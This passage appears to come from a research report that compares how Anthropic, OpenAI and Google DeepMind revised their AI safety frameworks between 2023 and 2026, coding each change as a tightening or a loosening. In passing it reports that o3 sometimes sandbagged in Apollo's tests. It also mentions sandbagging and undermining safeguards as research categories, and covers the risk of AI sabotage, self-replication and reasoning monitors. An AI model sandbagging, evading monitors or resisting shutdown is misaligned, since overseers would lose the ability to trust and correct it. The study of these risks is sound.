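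Those grades can rise even when pause pledges weaken. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+. By July the grades had risen to B- and C-, although both companies had weakened their rules on pausing or withholding a model in the meantime. Google DeepMind's grade fell from C+ to C over the same period, after a revision in which Zhu counted more tightenings than loosenings. The panel graded whole frameworks, so new material could make up for a weaker pause rule, and the Future of Life Institute describes the latest frameworks as "fuller" but with "weak teeth". The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the grades are weak evidence for it because each reviewer chose how much weight to give each part of a framework, one of the seven reviewers was new to the panel, and none of the four companies' grades moved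 by more than one step.

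## Anthropic before Claude Opus 4, 2023 to May 2025

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times before it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards, on May 22, 2025. Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay a launch whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements for them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to British government proposals, describes this commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company expected the main ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that could start to matter within a year or two. Opus 4 launched twenty months later, so Anthropic made all three revisions as those requirements came closer to applying.

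### Version 2.0, October 2024

Under version 1.0, Anthropic set its tests to trigger somewhat below the dangerous level of ability. If a model triggered one before the ASL-3 security measures were ready, the company had to stop training and analyze the risk. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training could resume only once the measures were in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this with a duty to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve measures that were quicker or simpler than the full standard if they gave the same level of assurance. Examples included blocking some of the model's answers and moving the weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or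 delete the weights, but it expected this to be rare.

Anthropic kept part of the pause, still promising not to train further models as capable as one that requires ASL-3 security until that security was in place. But it dropped the automatic stop at the first warning sign and a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its list of the most notable changes mentions neither. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the new approach as "more flexible and nuanced" and says that the company was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It did keep that commitment in principle, since interim measures have to be as protective as the measures they replace. In practice, though, training no longer stops automatically because of a test result, and two executives decide whether the interim measures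 are adequate.

Anthropic also made it easier to lower its requirements. Version 1.0 allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. A footnote in version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower them if any other frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not cite this footnote for either of its 2025 revisions, and in 2026 it removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

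The testing schedule is a simpler case, because Anthropic had just missed a deadline. Version 1.0 required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and also every three months. In a review published with version 2.0, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the old policy:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
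- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks named in the policy without updating the policy, which the wording arguably required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the promised safety buffer, which was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous.

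Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It responded to the weak techniques by tracking such gaps, but for the late round and the missing buffer it changed the rules. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and removed the sixfold figure. Anthropic explained that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and that nobody could yet predict a precise buffer with confidence.

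The old interval was binding, since keeping it would have meant roughly twice as many rounds of testing over the next six months. But meeting it took only staff time and computing power, and there is no sign that it put a launch at risk. The company's explanation for lengthening the interval is also plausible, because a rushed test can miss abilities that a slower one would find.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) thought a six-month gap between assessments was fine for the time being. But he objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, so the real gap could be longer. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy does mean at least every six months.

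Version 2.0 also turned a threshold into a checkpoint, which leads only to more testing and faster preparation. Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it passed half of a set of autonomy tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic concluded that this level of ability did not call for ASL-3, and it raised the threshold for stronger security to automating an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically accelerating AI progress. Seven months after version 2.0, Opus 4 crossed the mark on at least one test for the checkpoint, according to *Claude 4*, a primer that summarizes the model's system card. Anthropic gave Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards anyway but released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, and it is unclear whether Sonnet 4 would have met the old threshold.

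For ASL-3 itself, Anthropic replaced many specific measures with general criteria. For example, it had promised that the inputs and outputs of ASL-3 models would be kept for at least 30 days. In Version 2.0, keeping logs is only an example of how to meet the criteria, with no minimum period. Stein-Perlman first criticized the new security standard as too vague, then changed his mind. He reasoned that nobody knows in advance which measures will work best, so a promise to build particular ones could waste resources.

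Most of the additions were procedural: written reports on capabilities and safeguards, more internal review, and advice from outside experts. One that looks more demanding was Anthropic's statement that it expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. But as Stein-Perlman notes, Anthropic had already reported in May 2024 that about 8 percent worked in security-adjacent areas. A year later the share was 5.2 percent, still within the expected range. The number of security staff may have grown with the company, but Anthropic could meet this expectation without increasing the share it already had.

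### Version 2.1, March 2025

Version 2.1 added CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines it as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic expected a model that reached this threshold to need ASL-4 safeguards, but left describing them to a future update.

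Anthropic also split its AI research threshold into AI R&D-4, for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and AI R&D-5, for dramatically accelerating AI progress. It defines dramatic acceleration as two years of average growth in effective compute within one year. It estimates that average at about 35-fold a year, so the AI R&D-5 threshold is roughly a thousandfold increase.

No Anthropic model was close to CBRN-4 at the time. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, to be sufficiently far below even CBRN-3, and it later ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards on Opus 4. Anthropic (2025) also determined in a pilot report on sabotage risk that Opus 4 did not reach AI R&D-4, let alone AI R&D-5. The new thresholds therefore required some extra testing in the six months after the revision, but no new safeguards.

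The split was partly a loosening. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected that automating an entry-level researcher would require protection against theft by states. Version 2.1 requires only ASL-3 security for that capability, which it calls AI R&D-4. In exchange, version 2.1 requires Anthropic to make a written case that it has reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals, which had been only an expectation in version 2.0. Neither change affected a model in 2025, but both mattered much more by February 2026, when Anthropic found AI R&D-4 hard to rule out.

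### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. In the changelog for version 2.1, it said it would not keep this commitment for successive levels, because thresholds do not naturally come in groups. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

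On the day Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy does not contain.

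Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic had published thresholds above CBRN-3 and assessed whether the model needed ASL-4 safeguards, but it had not published the evaluations in its policy or said what those safeguards would consist of. The labels are also confusing, because Anthropic's pilot report calls AI R&D-4 an "ASL-4" threshold although the policy requires only ASL-3 security for it.

Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025. The training data for Opus 4 included public information up to that month, so at least some of the training took place then or later, which makes the timing awkward for the company. But version 2.0 had already weakened the promise by requiring Anthropic to set the ASL-4 thresholds and check a model against them before deployment rather than before training. Version 2.1 met the deadline for setting the thresholds, since it came seven weeks before Opus 4 was deployed.

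### Version 2.2 and the insiders

On May 14, 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote that sets which employees its ASL-3 security must stop from stealing model weights. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", and defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Because the definition depends on access, an employee with no special skill or foreign backing can count as sophisticated.

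Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, objected the day after the launch. Anthropic had not explained which systems it meant or how many employees could get access, and Greenblatt thought the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff. The exclusion could also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal groups often break in by hacking an employee and using their access.

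Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had been out of compliance before the change. The policy required ASL-3 security, or equally protective interim measures, as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic's security already met the old standard, the timing of the change is hard to explain. Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to maintain, and considered the immediate danger low.

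Anthropic called the revision minor and gave a reason for each threshold. It said the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. At AI R&D-4, it said, the danger comes mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Greenblatt replied that a stolen model could spread widely and that a less careful developer could use one to speed up its own research.

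This explanation addresses whether the old standard was necessary, but not whether Anthropic had met it. The public evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic had introduced two-party control, which requires employees who need access to the weights to give a reason and get a second person's approval. But its *Activating ASL3 protections*, published at the launch, lists "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" among the things the company still had to improve.

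### The safeguards Anthropic switched on

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that the model had reached the CBRN-3 capability threshold. It called this a precaution, but its policy required those safeguards for any model it could not show to be far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had acted more voluntarily after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model whether or not tests showed a need for them.

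Anthropic could probably have found grounds to avoid the ASL-3 safeguards. According to *Claude 4*, Opus 4 outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about bioweapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. In a trial of how much the model helped people, the improvement was below Anthropic's 2.8-fold threshold, but close enough that the company could not rule out ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it was not certain that the model posed severe bioweapon risks. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, which is evidence against the view that it always interprets its tests in the least burdensome way.

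Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Classifiers screen conversations for help with biological weapons. Anthropic described the extra computing they require as "moderate", without giving a number, and expected them to block some legitimate requests. There is no public estimate of the money spent or of any delay to the launch. On the 0 to 3 scale, the engineering work scores 2 because it required new projects and a lasting expense.

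### Coding the changes

| Version | Change | Direction | Cost | Was the old wording binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Automatic pause gives way to interim measures | Loosened | – | Not within six months; possibly within twelve |
| 2.0 | Testing interval goes from three months to six | Loosened | – | Yes |
| 2.0 | Autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Loosened | – | Undetermined |
| 2.0 | Specific ASL-3 measures become general criteria | Loosened | – | Not within six months; possibly within twelve |
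| 2.0 | New reports and reviews | Added | 1 | – |
| 2.0 | Expected share of security staff | Added | 0 | – |
| 2.1 | CBRN-4 | Added | 1 | – |
| 2.1 | Written case required at AI R&D-4 | Tightened | 0 to 1 | No |
| 2.1 | Expectation of state-proof security at AI R&D-4 dropped | Loosened | – | No |
| 2.1 | Promise to define the next level dropped | Loosened | – | Disputed |
| 2.2 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Loosened | – | Probably |

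Versions 2.1 and 2.2 fit the hypothesis best. Within about six weeks, Anthropic added thresholds that no model was near and relaxed a security rule that was about to apply. But the ASL-3 safeguards were binding too, and Anthropic kept nearly all of them. Version 2.2 kept the wording of all eleven criteria in the two ASL-3 standards and changed only which insiders the security standard covers. If those eleven criteria and the insider rule were the only binding commitments among the 69 that Zhu counts in version 2.2, a single random change would have had about a 17 percent chance of affecting a binding one. The insider change, made in a footnote, is therefore weak statistical evidence for the hypothesis, even if its timing is suspicious.

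The code for the pause depends on the length of the window. A six-month window starting at version 2.0 ends in mid-April 2025, five weeks before the launch of Opus 4. A twelve-month window includes the launch, and the old rule might have stopped the model's training if the model triggered a warning sign before ASL-3 security was ready. The code for the ASL-4 promise depends on whether the coder compares version 2.1 with the original policy or with version 2.0, which had already moved the deadline.

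The insider code is the most consequential and the easiest to dispute. Anthropic's published explanation of the change does not include two facts that would do much to settle the dispute: how many employees could request access to the weights in May 2025, and whether Anthropic's controls on them met the old standard when it first concluded that it could not rule out CBRN-3.

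## OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

On April 15, 2025, a month before Anthropic changed its rule on insiders, OpenAI replaced the December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework with version 2. The next day it released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. By Zhu's count, version 2 loosened 30 of the beta's 41 commitments and tightened two. Whether this supports the claim that developers loosen commitments where they bind depends on which thresholds OpenAI's models were approaching that spring.

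### How close the models were to High

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published in January 2025, rated the model Medium for persuasion, autonomy and CBRN, and Low for cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI gave its first Medium rating in cybersecurity to deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) also said that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would raise their rating to High. OpenAI expected them to reach that level soon.

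OpenAI repeated the warning on April 16. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) rated neither model High in any category. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, both models scored above an 80th-percentile expert (63 percent) but below the expert consensus (80 percent).

Both models were further from the threshold in cybersecurity. Given twelve attempts at each, o3 solved 59 percent of professional-level hacking challenges. But neither model could complete either of two simulated network attacks unless the testers supplied part of the solution. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, gave both models four hard challenges, and neither solved any.

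In June, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology, as Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. On July 17 it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its user, and for the first time treated a model as High. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the biological and chemical safeguards as a precaution.

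The High threshold in biology was near on April 15 and in effect within about three months. The High threshold in cybersecurity was distant, although that classification is less certain because the rating rose from Low to Medium in under four weeks. The Critical threshold was distant in every category.

### The deployment rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* allowed the company to deploy only models with a "post-mitigation score" of Medium or below. To get this score, OpenAI would test the model for dangerous abilities without safeguards and then with them. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) restated the rule in February 2025, two months before the company replaced it.

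Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated High instead needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether they do. As before, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

This loosens the framework, because it replaces a fixed ceiling with OpenAI's judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls it "a rather large retreat on the commitments" but doesn't think it changes much in practice. Under both versions, OpenAI can release a dangerous model once it has added safeguards that reduce the risk. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI never says how sure it has to be that the safeguards work.

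The old ceiling was also easier to meet than it sounds, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will do badly on a test made of them, even if users could get past the refusals with a jailbreak. Deep research scored above 20 percent on every part of a test about creating biological threats when it had no safeguards, but with them it refused so reliably that it scored zero on all the physical steps. OpenAI calls this way of checking safeguards "flawed", and Stein-Perlman agrees. Under version 2, the company has to argue that its safeguards resist jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

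The old rule would therefore probably not have held back ChatGPT agent. But in the beta OpenAI also promised to test the "worst known case" with safeguards in place, which a strict reader could take to include jailbreaks.

Mowshowitz is also uneasy that the new rules took effect right before the o3 launch. But OpenAI had rated deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, Medium in all four categories, so o3 could probably have launched under the beta too.

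OpenAI also changed the definition of High in biology. In the beta, a model also counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. Version 2 covers new threats only at Critical, and mostly only "highly dangerous" ones. But OpenAI now measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so newer AI tools can't raise the baseline. Mowshowitz considers the biological thresholds stronger overall. The deleted criterion was not yet restricting any models. When experts used deep research to work through 31 scenarios for designing new threats, none reached High.

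### Persuasion and the lower ratings

OpenAI stopped rating models Low or Medium because, it said, these levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is an odd description of Medium, which was the highest rating the deployment rule allowed, though the line between Medium and High remains as the High threshold. Outsiders no longer get early warnings like the one they got when deep research moved up to Medium in cybersecurity.

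OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI (2023) had defined Medium as matching typical human writing, and High as matching a "country-wide change agent". Axios noted in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that the company's recent models had already reached Medium. In one test, raters compared model and human replies to posts from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. Deep research and the other models ranked between the 80th and 90th percentiles of the human writers, and OpenAI had seen no model do far better than people.

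OpenAI says it dropped persuasion because the framework now covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also has to be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz replies that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it, which would make the harm irreversible. Stein-Perlman thinks dropping the category was right, despite some worry about manipulation and deception.

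One statement from OpenAI suggests that concern about persuasion may have delayed a release. In February, the company wrote that it would offer deep research only in ChatGPT, and not in its API (the service through which other companies build on its models), until it had rethought how to assess persuasion, according to All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*. OpenAI soon withdrew the statement, saying that the wording was a mistake and the two matters were separate, according to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. After dropping persuasion from the framework, it released deep research models to outside developers, as announced in OpenAI's *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*.

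Although the sequence of events looks suspicious, the beta framework let OpenAI deploy any model rated Medium, so it did not require the delay even if persuasion was the real reason for it. OpenAI did avoid some testing, since it published no persuasion results for o3, which it would have had to rate under the beta. But this saved little work because OpenAI already had the tests.

### Testing and outside checks

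In the beta, OpenAI promised to test continually, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. A footnote in version 2 covers models that OpenAI makes by distilling (training another model to imitate), fine-tuning or compressing one it has already found to be below High. These "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased significantly.

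OpenAI was releasing improved models more often, and it planned to keep up with automated tests and occasional deeper studies. The exemption makes sense for a compressed copy, but it is riskier for a fine-tuned model when the original is already "on the cusp" of High, because a small gain could push the new model over the threshold. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI used the exemption to skip tests that the beta would have required.

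The beta also promised that independent third parties "will" audit the test results and that OpenAI would continue to give researchers and governments access to its models. Under version 2, OpenAI works with third parties on testing if it decides that a deployment warrants this and suitable testers are available. Version 2's change log mentions neither this change nor the exemption for derived models, which supports Mowshowitz's warning that the log is incomplete.

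In practice, OpenAI kept giving outsiders access. Before launching o3, it let American and British government institutes test the model, along with METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The access promise therefore only required what OpenAI would have done anyway. By contrast, Stein-Perlman says that OpenAI had ignored the audit promise, and calls the new clause "weaker but more honest". If so, the old promise was formally binding but had no effect. Even its formal strength is hard to code, because the beta let OpenAI decide when audits would happen.

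### If a rival releases first

Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic had added a similar exception six months earlier.

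Stein-Perlman approves of the clause because it could make OpenAI more willing to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, but doesn't trust the company to stay more protective. Mowshowitz also sees the logic but thinks the clause would give OpenAI an easy excuse, and would like a trusted third party to compare the two companies' safeguards.

When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI does not commit to acknowledging this publicly. A rival's careless release could therefore influence an ordinary deployment decision without OpenAI using the formal exception.

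### What OpenAI added

The most visible additions are five research categories, for abilities that OpenAI considers worth studying but not ready for a threshold. For each, it commits to work out how the harm could happen, develop better tests and share summaries of its findings "where feasible". It also lists a potential response:

| Research category | In the beta | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
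| Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Part of a tracked category | Report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Sandbagging: performing differently in safety tests than in real use | No category | Use tests that overcome it, or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability |
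| Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources | Part of a tracked category | Make it a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | No category | Make safeguards robust to it, if the model is High or Critical in a tracked category |
| Nuclear and radiological | Part of a tracked category | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

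Three of the five are demotions. The beta rated a model Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, and OpenAI could develop such a model further only with enough safeguards. Now OpenAI would respond to the same ability by deciding whether to track it. OpenAI considers these threats too poorly understood to set thresholds for them, while Mowshowitz argues that autonomy is advancing too fast to wait.

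The rewrite adds two risks, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, and sandbagging was already a problem. In Apollo's tests, o3 sometimes sandbagged even when its instructions gave it no goal. OpenAI is still firmly committed only to doing research, and it was already studying related risks.

OpenAI also introduced Safeguards Reports, which must explain how each safeguard works and what risk remains. The accompanying Capabilities Reports are largely a new name for its old scorecard, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A more demanding addition requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before it makes wide internal use of a model that is High in cybersecurity. Stein-Perlman welcomes this attention to internal use, but finds it unclear whether the rule applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy.

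For Critical models, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It specified none in version 2 and expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Models were still far from Critical, so the promise did not restrict development at the time.

The same is true of a change to the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In the beta, a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". In version 2, doing so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" is enough. This tightening is easy to miss, but OpenAI applied the new wording to Astra in 2026.

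### Coding the changes

| Change | Direction | Threshold in April 2025 | Was the old wording binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ceiling becomes "sufficiently minimize" | Loosened | Near in biology | Probably not |
| Low and Medium ratings end | Loosened | None | Yes, but cheap to keep |
| Persuasion no longer limits releases | Loosened | Distant | No |
| Persuasion tests end | Loosened | None | Yes, but cheap to keep |
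| Derived models ordinarily exempt | Loosened | Near in biology | Undetermined |
| Outside access becomes discretionary | Loosened | None | Probably not |
| Audits become discretionary | Loosened | None | Undetermined |
| Rival-release clause | Loosened | Near in biology | Probably not |
| Autonomous replication becomes a research category | Loosened | Distant | No |
| Two new research categories | Added (cost 1) | None | – |
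| Safeguards Reports | Added (cost 1 to 2) | Near in biology | – |
| Misalignment safeguards for internal use | Added (cost 1) | Distant | – |
| Wider definition of Critical in cybersecurity | Tightened (cost 0) | Distant | No |

The additions fit the tightening claim fairly well, because most of them require research or paperwork, or apply to capability levels that no model had reached. The evidence for the loosening claim is weaker, because although several loosenings are close to the biology threshold, it is hard to find one that clearly spared OpenAI a delay. The old wording constrained OpenAI mainly through ratings and tests that took little effort to keep.

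OpenAI's treatment of persuasion and biology is the best evidence against the hypothesis. It dropped persuasion although no release clearly depended on doing so. It kept the requirement for biological safeguards after warning in February that its models would soon reach High. It then applied those safeguards to ChatGPT agent, although it could have argued that the model was below High. Some of this work began before the framework required it. For o3, OpenAI had already deployed a monitor that can block answers about biological and chemical threats. In a simulation on 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe, the monitor missed four.

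A critic can answer that OpenAI kept the requirement but gave itself more freedom to decide when the requirement is met. Stein-Perlman thinks the framework is too weak to constrain OpenAI in any case. Zhu's count can't settle the matter, because OpenAI, like Anthropic in version 3.0, loosened so many commitments that they would include some binding ones by chance.

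## Google DeepMind's four versions, 2024 to 2026

For each critical capability level, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold, a test result that indicates a model may reach the level before the next round of tests. DeepMind reports these alerts when it releases a model, so outsiders can check how close its models were to each level when it revised the framework. In the table below, "near" means that a model had set off the alert but the level was not yet live.

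| Revision | CBRN weapons | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Live | Near | No alert |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No alert, under a new definition | Near | No alert |

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the first alert, for cybersecurity, in the months after version 2.0. The CBRN entry for version 3.0 comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published seven weeks before that version. The entries for version 3.1 rely mainly on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also set off the cybersecurity alert, according to an extract from its model card on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas.

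### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

Google DeepMind wrote version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* to address risks that *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described as "beyond the reach of present-day models". Under this version, if a model set off an alert before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

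Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) loosened both commitments. Under this version, the response to an alert "may involve" a hold, and DeepMind intends to test its most powerful models "regularly". Version 2.0 also dropped a threshold for helping experts develop new biological threats, but extended the remaining biological threshold to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The old rule on holds would probably not have delayed anything in the following six months, because DeepMind had safeguards in place when it launched Deep Think.

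Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) emphasized the company's security recommendations and a "more rigorous" process for deploying dangerous models. The new process was demanding because, before the general release of any model that reached a misuse threshold, DeepMind had to write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and get it approved internally. Version 1.0 had described a similar procedure without tying it to any threshold.

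Six months later, DeepMind wrote a safety case for Deep Think. It launched the model with measures to block dangerous answers, automated and human review of suspicious use, and continuing attempts to find jailbreaks. This is a problem for the tightening claim, because DeepMind took on the commitment while every misuse threshold was distant, and within six months meeting it required substantial work.

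### What version 3.0 added

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called version 3.0 DeepMind's "most comprehensive approach yet". The most prominent addition was a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if people could use it to change others' beliefs and behavior systematically enough to cause severe harm. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier. The European Union's code of practice also covers manipulation, which may help explain why DeepMind added the threshold.

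DeepMind's models appear to have been far from the manipulation threshold when the company added it in September 2025. For the Gemini 3 Pro report, DeepMind ran an experiment with 610 people, some of whom talked with a chatbot while others read flashcards on the same topic. It then measured changes in their opinions and in their willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had more influence than the flashcards on most measures, but DeepMind found no significant difference between the two models, and the results "did not near alert thresholds". Gemini 2.5 Pro was already public in September 2025, so its results are the best evidence of how close DeepMind's models were to the threshold at that time. The tests are a real expense, but DeepMind has not had to add any safeguards because of the threshold.

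Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also requires an approved safety case before large-scale internal use of a model that has reached an AI research threshold, though no model was near such a threshold at the time.

Flynn and colleagues also say that DeepMind expanded its treatment of misalignment, and the rules for AI research now cover it. But DeepMind weakened the section on misalignment itself. In version 2.0 it called automated monitoring of a model's reasoning "an effective mitigation". In version 3.0 it called it "one possible mitigation", in a section it labels "illustrative only". Deep Think had solved three of eleven tests of whether a model understands its own situation and one of four tests of stealth, so the model was also far from this threshold.

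One tightening did affect a live threshold. DeepMind used to require an approved safety case only before general release, but now requires one before any external deployment, including a limited one.

### The AI research threshold loses its number

DeepMind's first example of dangerous acceleration was a model that triples the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, the threshold was AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 omits the number and the years and refers only to "historical rates". Zhu points out that DeepMind's announcement said this revision "sharpened" its definitions.

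DeepMind also removed the word "can", and this change may matter more. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of progress therefore doesn't reach the threshold until someone has used it and progress has sped up. The new threshold also doesn't fix the years for "historical rates", so these could come to include recent years in which AI had already accelerated the work.

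The threshold was not constraining DeepMind when it made these changes. Deep Think averaged 0.96 on five tasks from RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering on which a reference solution written by a human scores 1. DeepMind reported that this was below its alert threshold and that the model still lagged human performance overall. Two months after the revision, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro was "substantially below" the alert threshold.

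This evidence is imperfect because a model can make researchers much faster without doing well on such tasks by itself, though DeepMind considers that unlikely while scores remain low. Still, there is no sign that the old wording would have applied to a Gemini model in the following months. If it had, it would have called for Security Level 3 on the research organization RAND's scale, one level above what DeepMind had reported for Deep Think. So DeepMind removed the number before it could require stronger security, and the loosening claim, as defined here, does not count such a change.

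### The two thresholds that had set off alerts

Version 3.0 also rewrote the CBRN and cybersecurity thresholds, which DeepMind's models were closer to reaching. Previously, a model reached the CBRN threshold if it substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The new definition includes attackers with moderate resources, but requires "additional expected harm at severe scale" in DeepMind's reference scenarios.

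Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the alert that Deep Think had, even though it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about as well on a virology test. Google DeepMind calls the updated framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It also reports that further analysis showed Deep Think had not reached the old threshold, but does not say whether it finished this analysis before the revision.

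DeepMind gained little in the short run from the new definition, although the timing looks suspicious. Its security already met the recommended Level 2, and it kept the CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. At most, the change spared it a safety case and a formal approval for that model. Even this is doubtful, because outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro helped people with little technical training only minimally and sometimes hindered them.

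In version 2.0, a model reached the cybersecurity threshold by cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with using the AI tools of 2024. Version 3.0 removes this figure too, along with a separate threshold for automating attacks on poorly defended organizations. But it compares the model with having no generative AI at all, which makes the remaining threshold easier to reach.

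Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It failed all 13 challenges in a newer set that simulates complete attacks, and DeepMind concluded that it was below the threshold. DeepMind still uses these tests to estimate how much a model would reduce attackers' costs, so it may still use the old figure internally, but outsiders can no longer check a model against it.

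### Safety cases, competitors and councils

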